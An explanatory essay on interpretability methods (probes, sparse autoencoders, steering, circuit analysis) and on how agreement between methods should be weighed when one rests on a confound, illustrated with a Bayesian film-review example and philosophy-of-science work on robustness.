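# How far interpretability findings can be trusted when one supporting method rests on a spurious signal

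## What is an interpretability finding, and what makes a signal spurious?

Interpretability is the study of what information a neural network's internal numbers carry and how those numbers produce its output. The field exists because nobody writes those inner workings by hand. Developers design a training procedure that adjusts a very large set of parameters, and the finished network does things they cannot explain step by step. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the trained network as a learned algorithm that transforms data through a series of steps. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that tries to recover those steps.

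An interpretability finding is a claim about a network's internals based on measurements, for example, that a language model internally represents whether a prompt is a test. Researchers often support a finding with several methods. They may train a classifier on the network's internals, alter those internals and watch the output, search an automatically learned dictionary for a matching item, and then present the agreement between the results as evidence. Sometimes one of the methods turns out to have measured something else, such as the layout of the test questions. How much of the finding survives depends on what that method measured and on how much the researchers claimed.

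### Layers, activations and directions

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, does arithmetic on it with learned parameters, and outputs a new list. The numbers a network computes for a given input are its activations. A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and each of its layers computes a separate list of activations for each token.

Most current language models are transformers, an architecture in which every layer adds to a running list instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write the update at layer ℓ in roughly this way, leaving out a normalisation step:

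h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (a small network inside the layer) transforms each token's list separately. Both add their output to the list, so the list at layer 20 is the sum of the original encoding of the input words and everything the first twenty layers added. Traces of the words can therefore remain detectable many layers later, whether or not any layer uses them.

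Early work tried to interpret single neurons, or single entries in the list, with mostly disappointing results, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers now look more often for directions, which are vectors in the space of activations that stand for concepts. The further an activation points along a direction, the more of the concept it carries. These directions are usually called "features", but the definition of that term is not settled. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, count any interpretable property that neurons encode. In Barez and Wu's survey, a feature must predict the concept and also have a causal effect on behaviour connected with it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, count any subspace of the activations and treat whether it means anything as a separate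 question. Two papers that report a "sentiment feature" can therefore have shown quite different things.

### The families of method

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka divide interpretability methods into those that only observe a network, such as input attribution, probes and sparse autoencoders, and those that interfere with it.

Input attribution scores each piece of the input by its influence on the output, for instance by calculating how much the output would change if that piece changed slightly. A result is positive when the high scores fall on the words a person would expect to matter. In its basic form, the method doesn't show what happens inside the network between input and output.

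A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that predicts a property of the input from a model's activations. The researcher records activations for many labelled inputs, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. A positive result is accuracy well above a baseline, so it depends heavily on which baseline the researcher chooses.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary:

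h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

Here each φ is a direction in the dictionary, and nearly all the weights α are zero for any one input. Training uses no labels. Afterwards, a person or a language model reads the texts on which a direction is most active and names it. A positive result is a direction whose activity follows a recognisable concept, ideally on new text as well.

Interventions change a network's activations while it runs. Ablation overwrites some activations with zeros or an average, and the result is positive if the model's behaviour gets worse. Activation patching copies some activations from a run on one input into a run on another, and the result is positive if the output moves towards the output for the first input. Steering adds a direction to the activations or removes it, and the result is positive if the model's behaviour shifts as expected, for example towards more cheerful text.

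Circuit analysis usually builds on these interventions. Researchers treat the network as a graph of components that pass information to one another, and search for a subgraph, the circuit, that carries out one task. They hope to show that the circuit is sufficient (it reproduces the behaviour while everything outside it receives uninformative activations) and necessary (the behaviour suffers without it). Barez and colleagues write that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explain 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour.

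Interpretability methods also differ in where they start. In what Sharkey and colleagues call reverse engineering, researchers start with the network's parts and ask what each one does. In concept-based interpretability, they start with a human concept and look for the part that corresponds to it. Probes are concept-based, so they share a weakness of that approach, which is that the researcher decides what counts as success before the experiment starts.

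### Present, used, computed

Suppose a network classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and somebody claims to have found "where it handles sentiment". That could mean at least three things. The weakest is a claim of presence, that the activations at some layer contain information about sentiment. A claim of use adds that the network's classification depends on that information. The strongest is a claim about the algorithm, which describes the steps by which the network computes the sentiment and turns it into a classification.

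A probe that separates favourable from unfavourable reviews at layer 8 supports a claim of presence, but the sources differ on how to word that claim. Barez and colleagues take a successful probe to establish that a property "is encoded". Joshi and colleagues, whose example is a model refusing a request, conclude only that refusal can be decoded from the layer, and explicitly not that the model represents it there. The stricter wording seems safer, because the researcher adds the probe to the model and what it extracts depends partly on the probe itself.

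An SAE feature that activates on words of praise is evidence of the same grade. A convincing name does not raise the grade, even when it predicts the feature's activity on new text. Input attribution does not quite fit this scheme, because it supports claims about the input rather than about what any layer contains. If it picks out "dreadful", for example, that suggests the verdict depends on that word.

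To get from presence to use, the researcher has to intervene. One technique is amnesic probing, which deletes what the probe found. If w is the probe's direction, the researcher replaces each activation h by

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which is h with its component along w taken out. If the network then misjudges reviews it used to judge correctly, the deleted information probably mattered. The inference has a hole on each side. If nothing changes, the network may still hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues point out. If the verdicts do get worse, the deletion may have removed something besides sentiment.

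Patching is the complementary test. The researcher takes the component along w from the run on a favourable review, inserts it into the run on an unfavourable one, and checks whether the verdict flips. Steering gives somewhat weaker evidence that the network uses w, because it shows that a push along w can change the verdict but not whether anything in the network pushes along w when it processes an ordinary review.

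Neither the probe nor the patching test shows which algorithm the network uses. One proposal might be that early layers score individual words, one attention head reverses the score after "not", and later layers add up the scores. A network that had memorised "not good" as a unit could also pass both tests. Telling the two explanations apart requires experiments for which they predict different outcomes. For example, one could swap the activations of the supposed negation head between "good" and "not good" and check that the verdict changes as the proposal requires. Every step of the proposal needs a test like that. Even then, the results count only against the alternative explanations that someone thought to test.

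Joshi and colleagues describe much of this using Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which ranks questions as associational (does A go with B?), interventional (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual (for this very input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence at one level is not enough to support claims at the next. In their account, an experiment that induces refusal by manipulating activations shows that intervening at that place changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the experimenter has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt.

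### Where a spurious signal comes from

A spurious signal is something in the inputs, the network or the method that produces a positive result without the claimed mechanism being there. Whether a signal is spurious therefore depends on the finding it is used to support. For example, a probe that picks up only the word "dreadful" is sound evidence that the word can be decoded at layer 8, but it is spurious evidence that the network forms an overall judgement of the review.

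A spurious signal may come from the data. Suppose the favourable reviews were mostly about dramas and the unfavourable ones mostly about horror films, or the favourable ones came from a website that prints a row of stars at the end. Genre and stars are then confounds, which means they vary together with sentiment, and a method may respond to them instead. Joshi and colleagues use a nearly identical example. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method that recovers what changes will recover a mixture of the two, and no analysis of those data can separate them. Adding more reviews of the same sort won't help, because the method needs reviews in which either sentiment or topic changes while the other stays the same.

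A spurious signal may also come from structure that the network has without any learning. A network with random parameters still passes its input along in scrambled form, so words that go with praise remain somewhat distinguishable from words that go with blame. This is why a sentiment probe reported in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) did better than guessing on a randomly initialised copy of BERT, an early transformer language model.

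The method itself can also create the effect it reports. A very flexible probe can learn to compute sentiment from raw word information, and the researcher then credits the network with a computation that the probe performed. Interventions carry a similar risk. Adding a large enough vector just before the output may well change the network's verdict, regardless of how the network normally reaches it, and patching can activate a pathway that is idle in normal operation.

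Each source of spurious signal needs its own check, because passing one is little evidence of passing the others. Balanced data reveal reliance on genre and stars, and comparison with an untrained network reveals inherited structure. Control tasks train the probe on meaningless labels to show how much it can achieve through its own capacity.

### Four ways to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found brain regions that seemed to predict the photographs' emotional content. They had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

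The paper's main proposal is to treat an explanation of a network as a simplified stand-in that has to answer questions about the real thing. "What will the verdict on this review be?" is such a question, and so is "What would it be with this component forced to zero?" The quality of an explanation e is then its average error over the chosen questions q:

L(e) = average over q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

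where D measures how far apart two answers are. With this in hand the paper separates four failures that critics tend to lump together as "fragility".

The salmon result is an example of estimation error. Researchers can test only a finite number of questions and inputs, so the result varies with the sample, the random seed and the settings. Testing 600 directions for a correlation with sentiment at the 5% level would yield about thirty false positives on average if no direction were correlated with it. Ordinary statistical methods deal with this error through corrections for multiple testing, repetition and error bars.

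Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the allowed kind fits badly. For example, if the network stores sentiment along a curve but the researcher allows only straight directions, L(e) stays high for every candidate explanation. The researcher can fix this by allowing another kind of explanation.

Non-identifiability is the reverse situation, in which several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The paper gives a small example that carries over to the reviews. Let X be 1 for a favourable review and 0 otherwise. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the network outputs "favourable" if either is 1. One way to look for the circuit is to set everything outside a candidate to 0 and compare the verdicts with the full network's. A alone, B alone and the pair all match perfectly. A preference for small circuits rules out the pair but leaves A and B tied, and because swapping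 them changes nothing in the network, no preference that treats them alike can break the tie. Intervening on a single component can separate the explanations. If A is forced to 1 while the network reads an unfavourable review, the network outputs "favourable", but the explanation that contains only B predicts "unfavourable". The explanation that contains only A fails in the same way when B is forced to 1, so only the pair survives. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which intervention will separate the candidate explanations.

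The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest of the four and traces it to two conditions. Underspecification, where many predictive models fit the same activations, mainly affects probes, attribution and SAEs. Overdetermination, where any one of several pathways is enough to produce the behaviour, mainly affects ablation and circuit analysis.

The remaining failure is mismatch, which means measuring a different quantity from the one the claim is about. In the paper's example, a result showing that a concept can be decoded linearly is reported as evidence that the network computes it.

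For a supporting method, mismatch is probably the most common way to be spurious, though this is a judgement and not based on a count. The nearest thing to evidence is Joshi and colleagues' observation that purely associational results are often described in interventional or counterfactual language. They call this pattern recurring and illustrate it with well-known work on refusal, SAEs and automatic descriptions of neurons. One reason to expect mismatch is that researchers tend to add supporting methods that are easy to run. These methods measure whether information is present in a model, while the findings worth publishing are mostly about whether the model uses it or what algorithm the model runs. The other failures also tend to be easier to notice or to affect other kinds of evidence more. An estimate that came out well by luck tends not to replicate. A misspecified explanation scores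 badly, so hardly anyone would cite it as support. Non-identifiability does most harm to claims about the algorithm, and researchers seldom use a supporting probe to identify one.

Mismatch leaves no such trace, because the measurement is correct. One can predict the labels from these activations even when the stars at the foot of the page supply all the information, and one can do the same with the untrained network. Adding the vector did change the verdict. The error is in what the researcher concluded from these results. Statistical care does not help either, because another 50,000 reviews from the same website would only narrow the error bars around the accuracy of a very good star detector.

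## How much is agreement between methods worth when one of them may be confounded?

Most readers will feel reassured when a probe that might be a star detector agrees with an SAE feature and a steering experiment. We can use an invented example to calculate how much this agreement should raise their confidence.

Take the film-review network again, and the claim that it represents a reviewer's overall judgement along a direction w and uses that judgement to reach a verdict. Suppose the claim is as likely to be true as false before any experiment. We test it with a probe, a search through an SAE's dictionary, and steering along w. Each method gives a positive result with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. Real methods have unequal and mostly unknown error rates, but equal round numbers keep the example simple.

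### Three methods with separate errors

One positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, which means that it is four times more probable if the claim is true. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on the claim by this ratio. If the methods err independently, so that once we know whether the claim is true one method's result tells us nothing about another's, the ratios multiply as well:

4 × 4 × 4 = 64

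Even odds become 64 to 1, a probability of 64/65, or 0.985.

Now suppose the probe turns out to have been responding to the row of stars at the foot of each page, so it would have come out positive whether or not the claim was true. Its likelihood ratio drops to 1. The other two methods still give 4 × 4 = 16, so the probability of the claim is 16/17, or 0.941. The doubt has grown from about 1.5% to about 6%, but the claim is still well supported.

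Wimsatt (1981) gives the classic philosophical defence of this reasoning in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*. He calls a result robust if several independent ways of detecting, measuring or deriving it agree. An argument in which every step must hold gets weaker as it gets longer. If each of m steps fails with probability p, the whole argument succeeds with probability (1 − p)^m, so an argument with ten steps and a 5% risk at each succeeds only 60% of the time. If there are instead m independent routes to one conclusion, and any one is enough, the probability that they all fail is p^m. In the invented case, the chance that all three methods endorse a false claim is 0.2³, or 0.008.

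Wimsatt also uses robustness to explain why a contradiction inside a scientific theory seldom makes the whole theory fail. Conclusions that depend on the faulty assumption lose that support, but results that also have independent support survive. Likewise, a claim that loses its probe survives if two sound methods still support it. But Wimsatt warns that separate methods may share a source of error that nobody has noticed, in which case the robustness is an illusion.

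### One confound behind all three

The stars could have fooled more than the probe. The SAE may have learned a feature for the row of stars, and steering along w may change the verdict because the network itself goes by the stars. Let such a shared confound be present with probability 0.3, whether or not the claim is true, and let it force every method to come out positive. When it is absent, the methods behave as before. The probability that n methods all come out positive is then

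if the claim is true: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8ⁿ

if the claim is false: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2ⁿ

The probability that all three methods support the claim is 0.6584 if the claim is true and 0.3056 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.6584/0.3056 = 2.15, which raises the probability of the claim from 0.50 to 0.68. One method alone would have given a ratio of 0.86/0.44 = 1.95 and a probability of 0.66, so the second and third methods together add about two percentage points.

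| Methods, all positive | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.860 | 0.440 | 1.95 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.748 | 0.328 | 2.28 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.658 | 0.306 | 2.15 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.587 | 0.301 | 1.95 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.529 | 0.300 | 1.76 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.375 | 0.300 | 1.25 | 0.56 |

The ratio peaks at two agreeing methods. Four provide very slightly weaker evidence than a single method does, and as the number of methods grows further, the ratio falls towards 1, where agreement provides no evidence for or against the claim.

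Because the confound produces positive results whether or not the claim is true, the probability of agreement when the claim is false cannot fall below 0.3. The probability of agreement when it is true cannot exceed 1, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/0.3, or 3.33. (For a shared confound of probability c, the limit is 1/c.) The ratio falls over long runs of agreement because confounded methods agree more reliably than sound methods testing a true claim. A sound method misses a true claim one time in five, so ten sound methods all detect it only about 11% of the time, whereas ten confounded methods always agree. Long runs of agreement are therefore evidence for the confound, whose probability rises from 0.30 initially to 0.62 after three positive results and 0.89 after ten.

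Changing the second assumption removes the fall in the ratio. If sound methods never missed a true claim, the ratio would rise towards 3.33 and level off. If the confound made each method positive only half the time, independently of the others, three agreeing methods would give a ratio of 9.2, and further agreement would increase it.

In this model, the confound always produces a positive result, so a single negative proves that it is absent. Two positives and one negative have a likelihood ratio of 4 and put the probability of the claim at 0.80, which is higher than the 0.68 from three positives. Real confounds are less consistent, so nobody should hope for negatives, but when methods that each miss fairly often all return positives, their agreement is worth checking for a confound.

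Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, worked out the same effect for rare failures. In one example, a laboratory test for British clay is wrong 30% of the time, but for 1% of pots the maker's process causes a positive result 90% of the time, wherever the pot was made. Confidence that a pot is British peaks after five positive tests in a row, and further positives lower it towards 50%. Their model of police line-ups uses error rates from experiments on witnesses. In it, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 95% if there is a 1% chance that the line-up is biased against the suspect. They connect this with a Talmudic rule that a court of 23 judges had to acquit a defendant whom all of them found guilty.

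Confidence doesn't have to decline in their model either. If 80% of the contaminated pots were British, confidence would settle at 80%. If the test kept a little of its power on contaminated pots, confidence would dip and then recover, eventually approaching certainty. Gunn and colleagues also concede that real biases vary in strength and that the outcome depends heavily on how those strengths are distributed. For the same reason, the exact shape of the curve in the invented case deserves little trust. The ceiling is harder to avoid, and it matters even when a shared confound is unlikely. If the probability of a shared confound is 0.01 instead of 0.3, three agreeing methods are worth 29, less than half of the original 64.

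All this bears directly on what to do once a control has exposed the probe. Discarding it leaves two positive results, and their worth depends on r, the probability that the stars also fooled the SAE and the steering experiment:

(r + (1 − r) × 0.64) / (r + (1 − r) × 0.04)

At r = 0 this is 16, as before. It falls to 5 at r = 0.1, 1.6 at r = 0.5, and 1 at r = 1. Discarding one confounded method reduces the evidence by a factor of four. If the same confound reached the other two, they provide no evidence either, and even a modest suspicion that it did removes most of their value. So losing the probe's support matters less than the possibility that the remaining methods share its confound. The next section covers practical tests of whether two methods are independent.

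### Twelve models and five shared assumptions

Wimsatt's own example of illusory robustness is group selection, which is natural selection acting between groups of organisms rather than between individuals. By the 1970s biologists had built a number of mathematical models of it, with different simplifications, and almost all predicted that it would hardly ever matter in nature. Michael Wade then ran experiments on flour beetles in which group selection overwhelmed opposing individual selection across a wide range of conditions.

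Wade re-examined twelve models and found five recurring assumptions, all unrealistic and all unfavourable to group selection. Every model made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made all of them. One assumption was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce, although differences in reproduction affect selection much more. The modellers included both sympathisers and sceptics, so partisanship does not explain the pattern. Wimsatt attributes it to their shared habits of simplification, above all treating a group as a mere collection of individuals.

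Agreement among the twelve models carried little weight, even though twelve models by different people look like far more support than three methods applied to one set of film reviews. What the models had in common was enough to produce the answer.

### When variety confirms less than repetition

Many philosophers have defended the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) found exceptions. In some conditions, a hypothesis gains more support from several positive reports by one instrument than from the same number by independent instruments. They developed the argument in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, and then in a book, *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003).

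The model allows for doubt about both the hypothesis and the instruments. An instrument is either reliable, in which case it is always right, or a randomiser, which gives a positive report with a fixed probability whether or not the hypothesis is true. The British Society for the Philosophy of Science explains, in a summary of later work, that all reports from one source depend on a single variable for that source's reliability. Each report therefore also changes how far one trusts the source.

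A stripped-down version with two positive reports shows how the exception arises. Let an instrument be reliable with probability ρ = 0.3, and let a randomiser say yes with probability a = 0.2. If both reports come from one instrument, the likelihood ratio is

(ρ + (1 − ρ)a²) / ((1 − ρ)a²) = 0.328/0.028 = 11.7

If they come from two independent instruments, it is

[(ρ + (1 − ρ)a) / ((1 − ρ)a)]² = (0.44/0.14)² = 9.9

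Repeating a test with the same instrument can give stronger support than using a different one. An instrument that gives random results, and seldom positive ones, would hardly ever give two positives in a row, so a second positive is good evidence that the instrument works. In this version, repetition gives stronger support whenever (1 − ρ)(1 − a) is greater than one half, where ρ is the probability that an instrument is reliable and a is the probability that an unreliable one gives a positive result. This requires instruments that are probably unreliable and seldom give a positive result by chance.

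Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, objected to modelling unreliable sources as randomisers. He argued that they are often systematically biased and give the same wrong answer each time. Using the numbers above, suppose an unreliable instrument has a 0.2 probability of being one that always returns yes, and otherwise always returns no. A second yes from the same instrument then adds nothing, and the ratio stays at 0.44/0.14 = 3.1. Two independent instruments that both return yes still give 9.9, so varied evidence is again stronger than repeated evidence.

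Claveau found that once he allowed for degrees of independence between sources, more independence sometimes meant less confirmation. To see how this could happen, suppose that the SAE search and the steering experiment both rely on the researcher having picked the right layer. If the layer is right, both methods are reliable. If it is wrong, each returns its own noise, so the methods share their reliability but not their errors. The arithmetic is then the same as for the single randomiser, and with the same numbers their agreement is worth 11.7 instead of 9.9, because agreement is also evidence that the layer was right.

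In Claveau's model, such failures occur only when the sources are very likely to be unreliable. Claveau and Grenier later showed in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that the thesis can fail whatever the chance of unreliability, and concluded that it is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". Osimani and Landes (2023) are more optimistic in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*. In their model, reliable instruments can make occasional random errors, and unreliable ones can be biased but still somewhat informative. The thesis then fails in a considerably smaller range of cases and holds in most realistic ones, which they define as those where biased instruments are very biased.

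Which model of an unreliable source suits interpretability depends on how a method fails. A probe that reads the star ratings resembles Claveau's biased source. Retraining it on the same reviews with another random seed will give the same answer, which adds almost no evidence. An SAE feature that matched sentiment by luck, among many thousands in the dictionary, is closer to a randomiser. A second SAE trained from another seed would probably not reproduce a lucky match, so finding the match again is good evidence that it was not luck. Repetition therefore mainly protects against chance, but most of the problems described so far come from confounds. For those, the formal results still support using methods with different weaknesses.

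### Ruling out a rival explanation

Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, thinks independence is the wrong thing to look for. His main example is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid. Robert Brown saw it in 1827 in pollen from one plant, then in pollen from others, then in powdered minerals. Jean Perrin later cited such experiments as evidence that the fluid itself is in invisible motion.

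These experiments were far from independent. They shared the fluid, the way of suspending the particles and the surroundings, so anything misleading in one was likely to mislead in the next. Their results are also dependent if Perrin's hypothesis is false. If the real cause is a vital force in living matter, for example, seeing one kind of pollen move makes it far more likely that the next kind will move too. (In the invented case, the shared confound likewise makes three false positives nearly forty times more probable than separate errors would.) Yet the experiment with minerals clearly added something, and Schupbach argues that it did so by ruling out the vital force.

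On his account, a new method counts if it can discriminate between the hypothesis and a rival explanation of the earlier results that hasn't been ruled out. We should expect a positive result if the hypothesis is true and a negative one if the rival is. Other differences between the methods don't matter. A positive result then rules out the rival, and it supports the hypothesis more strongly the more plausible the rival was and the better it fitted the earlier results.

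By this standard, the three methods in the invented case support the sentiment interpretation less than they seem to. The SAE learned its dictionary without labels, so its result is evidence against the explanation that the probe constructed sentiment out of the labels. The steering result is evidence against the explanation that w has no connection with the output. Neither is evidence against the explanation that w represents a row of stars, because that explanation also predicts all three positive results.

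Strictly, the claim and the star explanation could both be true. The network might represent the reviewer's judgement while all three methods read the stars. Schupbach allows for rivals of this kind, which compete because accepting one leaves the other with nothing to explain. He splits the probability of the hypothesis into two parts, according to whether the rival is true. With H for the claim, S for the shared confound and E for the three positive results:

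P(H | E) = P(H | E, S) × P(S | E) + P(H | E, not S) × P(not S | E)

0.683 = 0.5 × 0.622 + 0.985 × 0.378

The three results count fully as evidence if the confound is absent, but not at all if it is present, in which case the claim stays at even odds. A researcher who could rule out the stars altogether would therefore raise the claim's probability from 0.68 to 0.985 without any new positive evidence for it.

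A positive result from a fourth method applied to the same reviews would lower the probability slightly, to 0.66. Suppose instead that the old probe is run again on reviews with the stars deleted, that it returns to its normal error rates, and that its new errors are independent of the old ones. A positive result then multiplies the ratio by 4, to 8.6, and raises the probability to 0.90, while a negative result lowers it to 0.35. Rerunning the old method on better data is therefore much more informative here than applying a new method to the old data, as Schupbach's account predicts and a simple preference for variety does not.

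The account has a gap that no method can close. Schupbach's formulas include a catch-all for every unstated explanation, and eliminating the stars does not reduce it. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) examines the account's limits when the agreement is between models rather than experiments. For modelling in general, *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) still describes it as contested whether such agreement is evidence at all.

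### Sceptics about robustness

In a chapter of *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (edited by Soler, Trizio and colleagues, 2012), Jacob Stegenga argues that robustness is least useful when scientists most need help, because in hard cases the methods disagree. His example is whether influenza travels long distances through the air. Clinicians said no, citing the pattern of outbreaks and how rarely staff caught it without close contact. Some virologists and occupational health experts said it might, citing mathematical models, some animal studies and an outbreak on a grounded aeroplane. Collecting more kinds of evidence would not have helped, since the problem came from having many kinds already and no agreed way to combine them.

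Stegenga adds that agreement looks more common than it is because historians mostly write about successes. Soler's introduction to the collection gives another reason, which is that referees often hold up a paper until its authors supply a further result that points the same way. Authors who know this have an incentive to leave out the methods that failed. Suppose a team tries five independent methods, none of them confounded, and reports three positive results whenever it has at least three. This happens with probability 0.942 if the claim is true and 0.058 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 16. A reader who believes the team tried only three methods will think the ratio is 64. This selective reporting weakens the evidence about as much as losing one of three methods would.

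Stegenga also doubts that anyone can say in general when two methods are different. Requiring different theories is too coarse, and requiring no shared assumptions is too strict. His best candidate is that the methods should differ in their doubtful assumptions. For example, a randomised trial may give a trustworthy answer about its own participants that does not carry over to other people. A case-control study, which compares people with a disease to people without it, may resemble the wider population but suffer from biased selection. If both find an effect, neither weakness alone explains the agreement. But deciding which assumptions are doubtful takes knowledge of the particular case, and he expects no general rule for it.

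Robert Hudson goes further in *Seeing Things* (2014). He argues that scientists established few of the celebrated results by collecting independent methods, and that they do better to rely on one procedure they have good reason to trust. He still sees value in a second experiment that targets a specific weakness in the first. Schupbach's position is quite similar, but he presents it as an account of robustness, while Hudson presents it as an alternative to robustness.

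The invented case supports much of the sceptics' argument. The number of agreeing methods was a poor guide to the probability of the claim, and one dependable test could outweigh several doubtful ones. But agreement can still be useful evidence, since two sound methods with separate errors still gave the claim a probability of 0.94 after the probe was excluded.

### Biases that run in opposite directions

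Epidemiologists face this problem constantly because they often cannot randomly assign people to exposures that might harm them. In *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2016) recommend combining approaches whose main sources of bias are unrelated, and stating the direction in which each bias is likely to push the result. Ideally, some of the biases should run in opposite directions, because they are then unlikely to explain why the approaches agree.

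Suppose one study of a vitamin comes from a country where mainly wealthy people take it, and another from a country where doctors give it mainly to the sick. Wealth makes the vitamin look better than it is, and illness makes it look worse, so apart from sampling error, the true benefit lies between the two estimates. If both studies find a benefit, there is one. The second study is enough to show this, since its bias works against finding a benefit, and the first limits how large the benefit can be. This reasoning depends on having the directions of the biases right. If doctors in the second country were giving the vitamin to their healthiest patients, both estimates would be too high and their agreement would mean very little.

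Film reviews are easier to manipulate than data about people. A researcher can build a second set of reviews in which the star ratings contradict the text, with five stars on the hostile reviews and one on the enthusiastic ones. A probe that learned to detect stars, which guaranteed it a good score on the original reviews, will get nearly all of these wrong, while one that learned to detect the reviewer's judgement will do about as well as before.

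In the invented case, testing the probe on the reversed reviews is a far better test than deleting the stars. Deletion yields a fresh result but leaves open whether the earlier three came from the stars. The probe cannot succeed on the reversed reviews if the confound is present, so a positive result also restores the earlier results to their full value, assuming the stars confounded either all the methods or none. The likelihood ratio then rises from 2.15 to 4⁴, or 256. If the probe fails, the probability of the claim drops to 0.55, close to where it began. The 256 also assumes that nothing other than the stars could have confounded every method. A 1% chance of another confound that would make all four tests positive whether or not the claim is true reduces the ratio to 26.

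## When do two methods count as independent, and how much agreement is required?

Two methods are independent here if a fault that causes a false positive in one doesn't make the other more likely to be wrong. Methods with different names may not be independent. A probe observes the network and steering interferes with it, but a researcher may have run both on the same reviews and along the same direction, so one fault could affect both results.

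The standard treatment comes from psychology. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, regard independence as "a matter of degree". Agreement between two nearly identical procedures shows that a measurement is reliable, while agreement between procedures that are as different as possible is evidence that it is valid. Retraining a probe from another random seed is close to the first case. How independent a probe and a steering experiment are depends on what they share.

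### A dependency check

A practical way to find out is to take the methods two at a time and ask whether both members of the pair depend on the same:

1. Prompts and labels. Any confound in a shared set of reviews reaches both methods. The sharing can be indirect. A researcher who searches thousands of SAE features for the one that best tracks "favourable" and "unfavourable" is using the labels too.
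2. Direction or feature. If one method chose the vector that the other tests, a mistake in the choice affects both.
3. Checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a network from one moment in its training. Methods that all run on one checkpoint can all pick up an accident of that training run. This is harmless if the claim concerns only that copy, but not if it concerns language models in general.
4. Outcome measure. Two interventions that score success in the same way will share any quirk of the score.
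5. Automated judge. Researchers often use a language model to name SAE features and to grade steered text, and one judge's habits can colour both results.

A "yes" does not disqualify the pair, but the researcher should then look for a specific fault in the shared item that would make both methods give a positive result even if the claim were false. If such a fault is plausible, the researcher should replace the item for one of the methods and rerun that method.

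The film-review case does badly on this check. The probe, the choice of SAE feature and the steering experiment all used the same reviews and the same checkpoint, and the steering direction w came from the probe. Only the outcome measures clearly differ, since the probe was measured by its accuracy and steering by the change in the network's verdict.

The outcome measure deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 attention heads (units that move information between tokens) in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, a task called indirect object identification. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, part of an online framework for judging claims about circuits, says the team both found and tested the circuit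 by intervening on activations. They measured how strongly the model preferred the right name to the wrong one. When they set every other head to its average activation, the circuit recovered 87% of that preference. Later work that silenced the other heads differently got less than 50%. Repeating the original test would have confirmed the 87% without revealing that the score depends on how the other heads are silenced.

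The best evidence on shared judges comes from benchmarks, the standard test sets used to compare models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected scores for 53 models on 56 benchmarks and examined what makes two benchmarks rank the models alike. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they compared the effects of testing the same concept and using the same answer format. When they divided formats into those graded by a language model and all others, the coefficient was 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept. With three formats instead of two, concept mattered (0.138), but less than format (0.275). Benchmarks are not interpretability methods, but a judge that can make two benchmarks rank models alike could presumably also make a feature's name and a steering result appear to agree.

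### How a steering vector inherits a confound

A little algebra shows why steering can have the same faults as a probe, even though steering is a causal method and a probe is only correlational.

Let s be 1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, and let t be 1 if the page ends in five stars and −1 if it ends in one. Suppose that a layer stores the reviewer's judgement along a direction u and the stars along a direction v at right angles to it, both of length 1:

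h = a·s·u + b·t·v + noise

The numbers a and b measure how strongly the layer stores each. A common recipe for a steering vector is to take the same labelled examples that trained the probe and subtract the average activation for one class from the average for the other. If half the reviews are favourable, half have five stars, and s and t have correlation ρ, this gives

w = 2a·u + 2ρb·v

In the original reviews the stars always match the text, so ρ = 1 and w contains the star direction at full strength. If the layer stores nothing about the reviewer's judgement, then a = 0 and w is the star direction mislabelled as "sentiment".

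Now add λw to the activations. If the verdict depends on the judgement with weight c and on the stars with weight d, it shifts by

λ(2a·c + 2ρb·d)

The shift is positive whenever the network relies on the stars, even at a = 0. If a = 0.25 and b = 1, with equal weights c and d, four fifths of the steering effect comes from the stars. Collecting reviews in which the correlation is only 0.5 still leaves two thirds of the effect coming from the stars.

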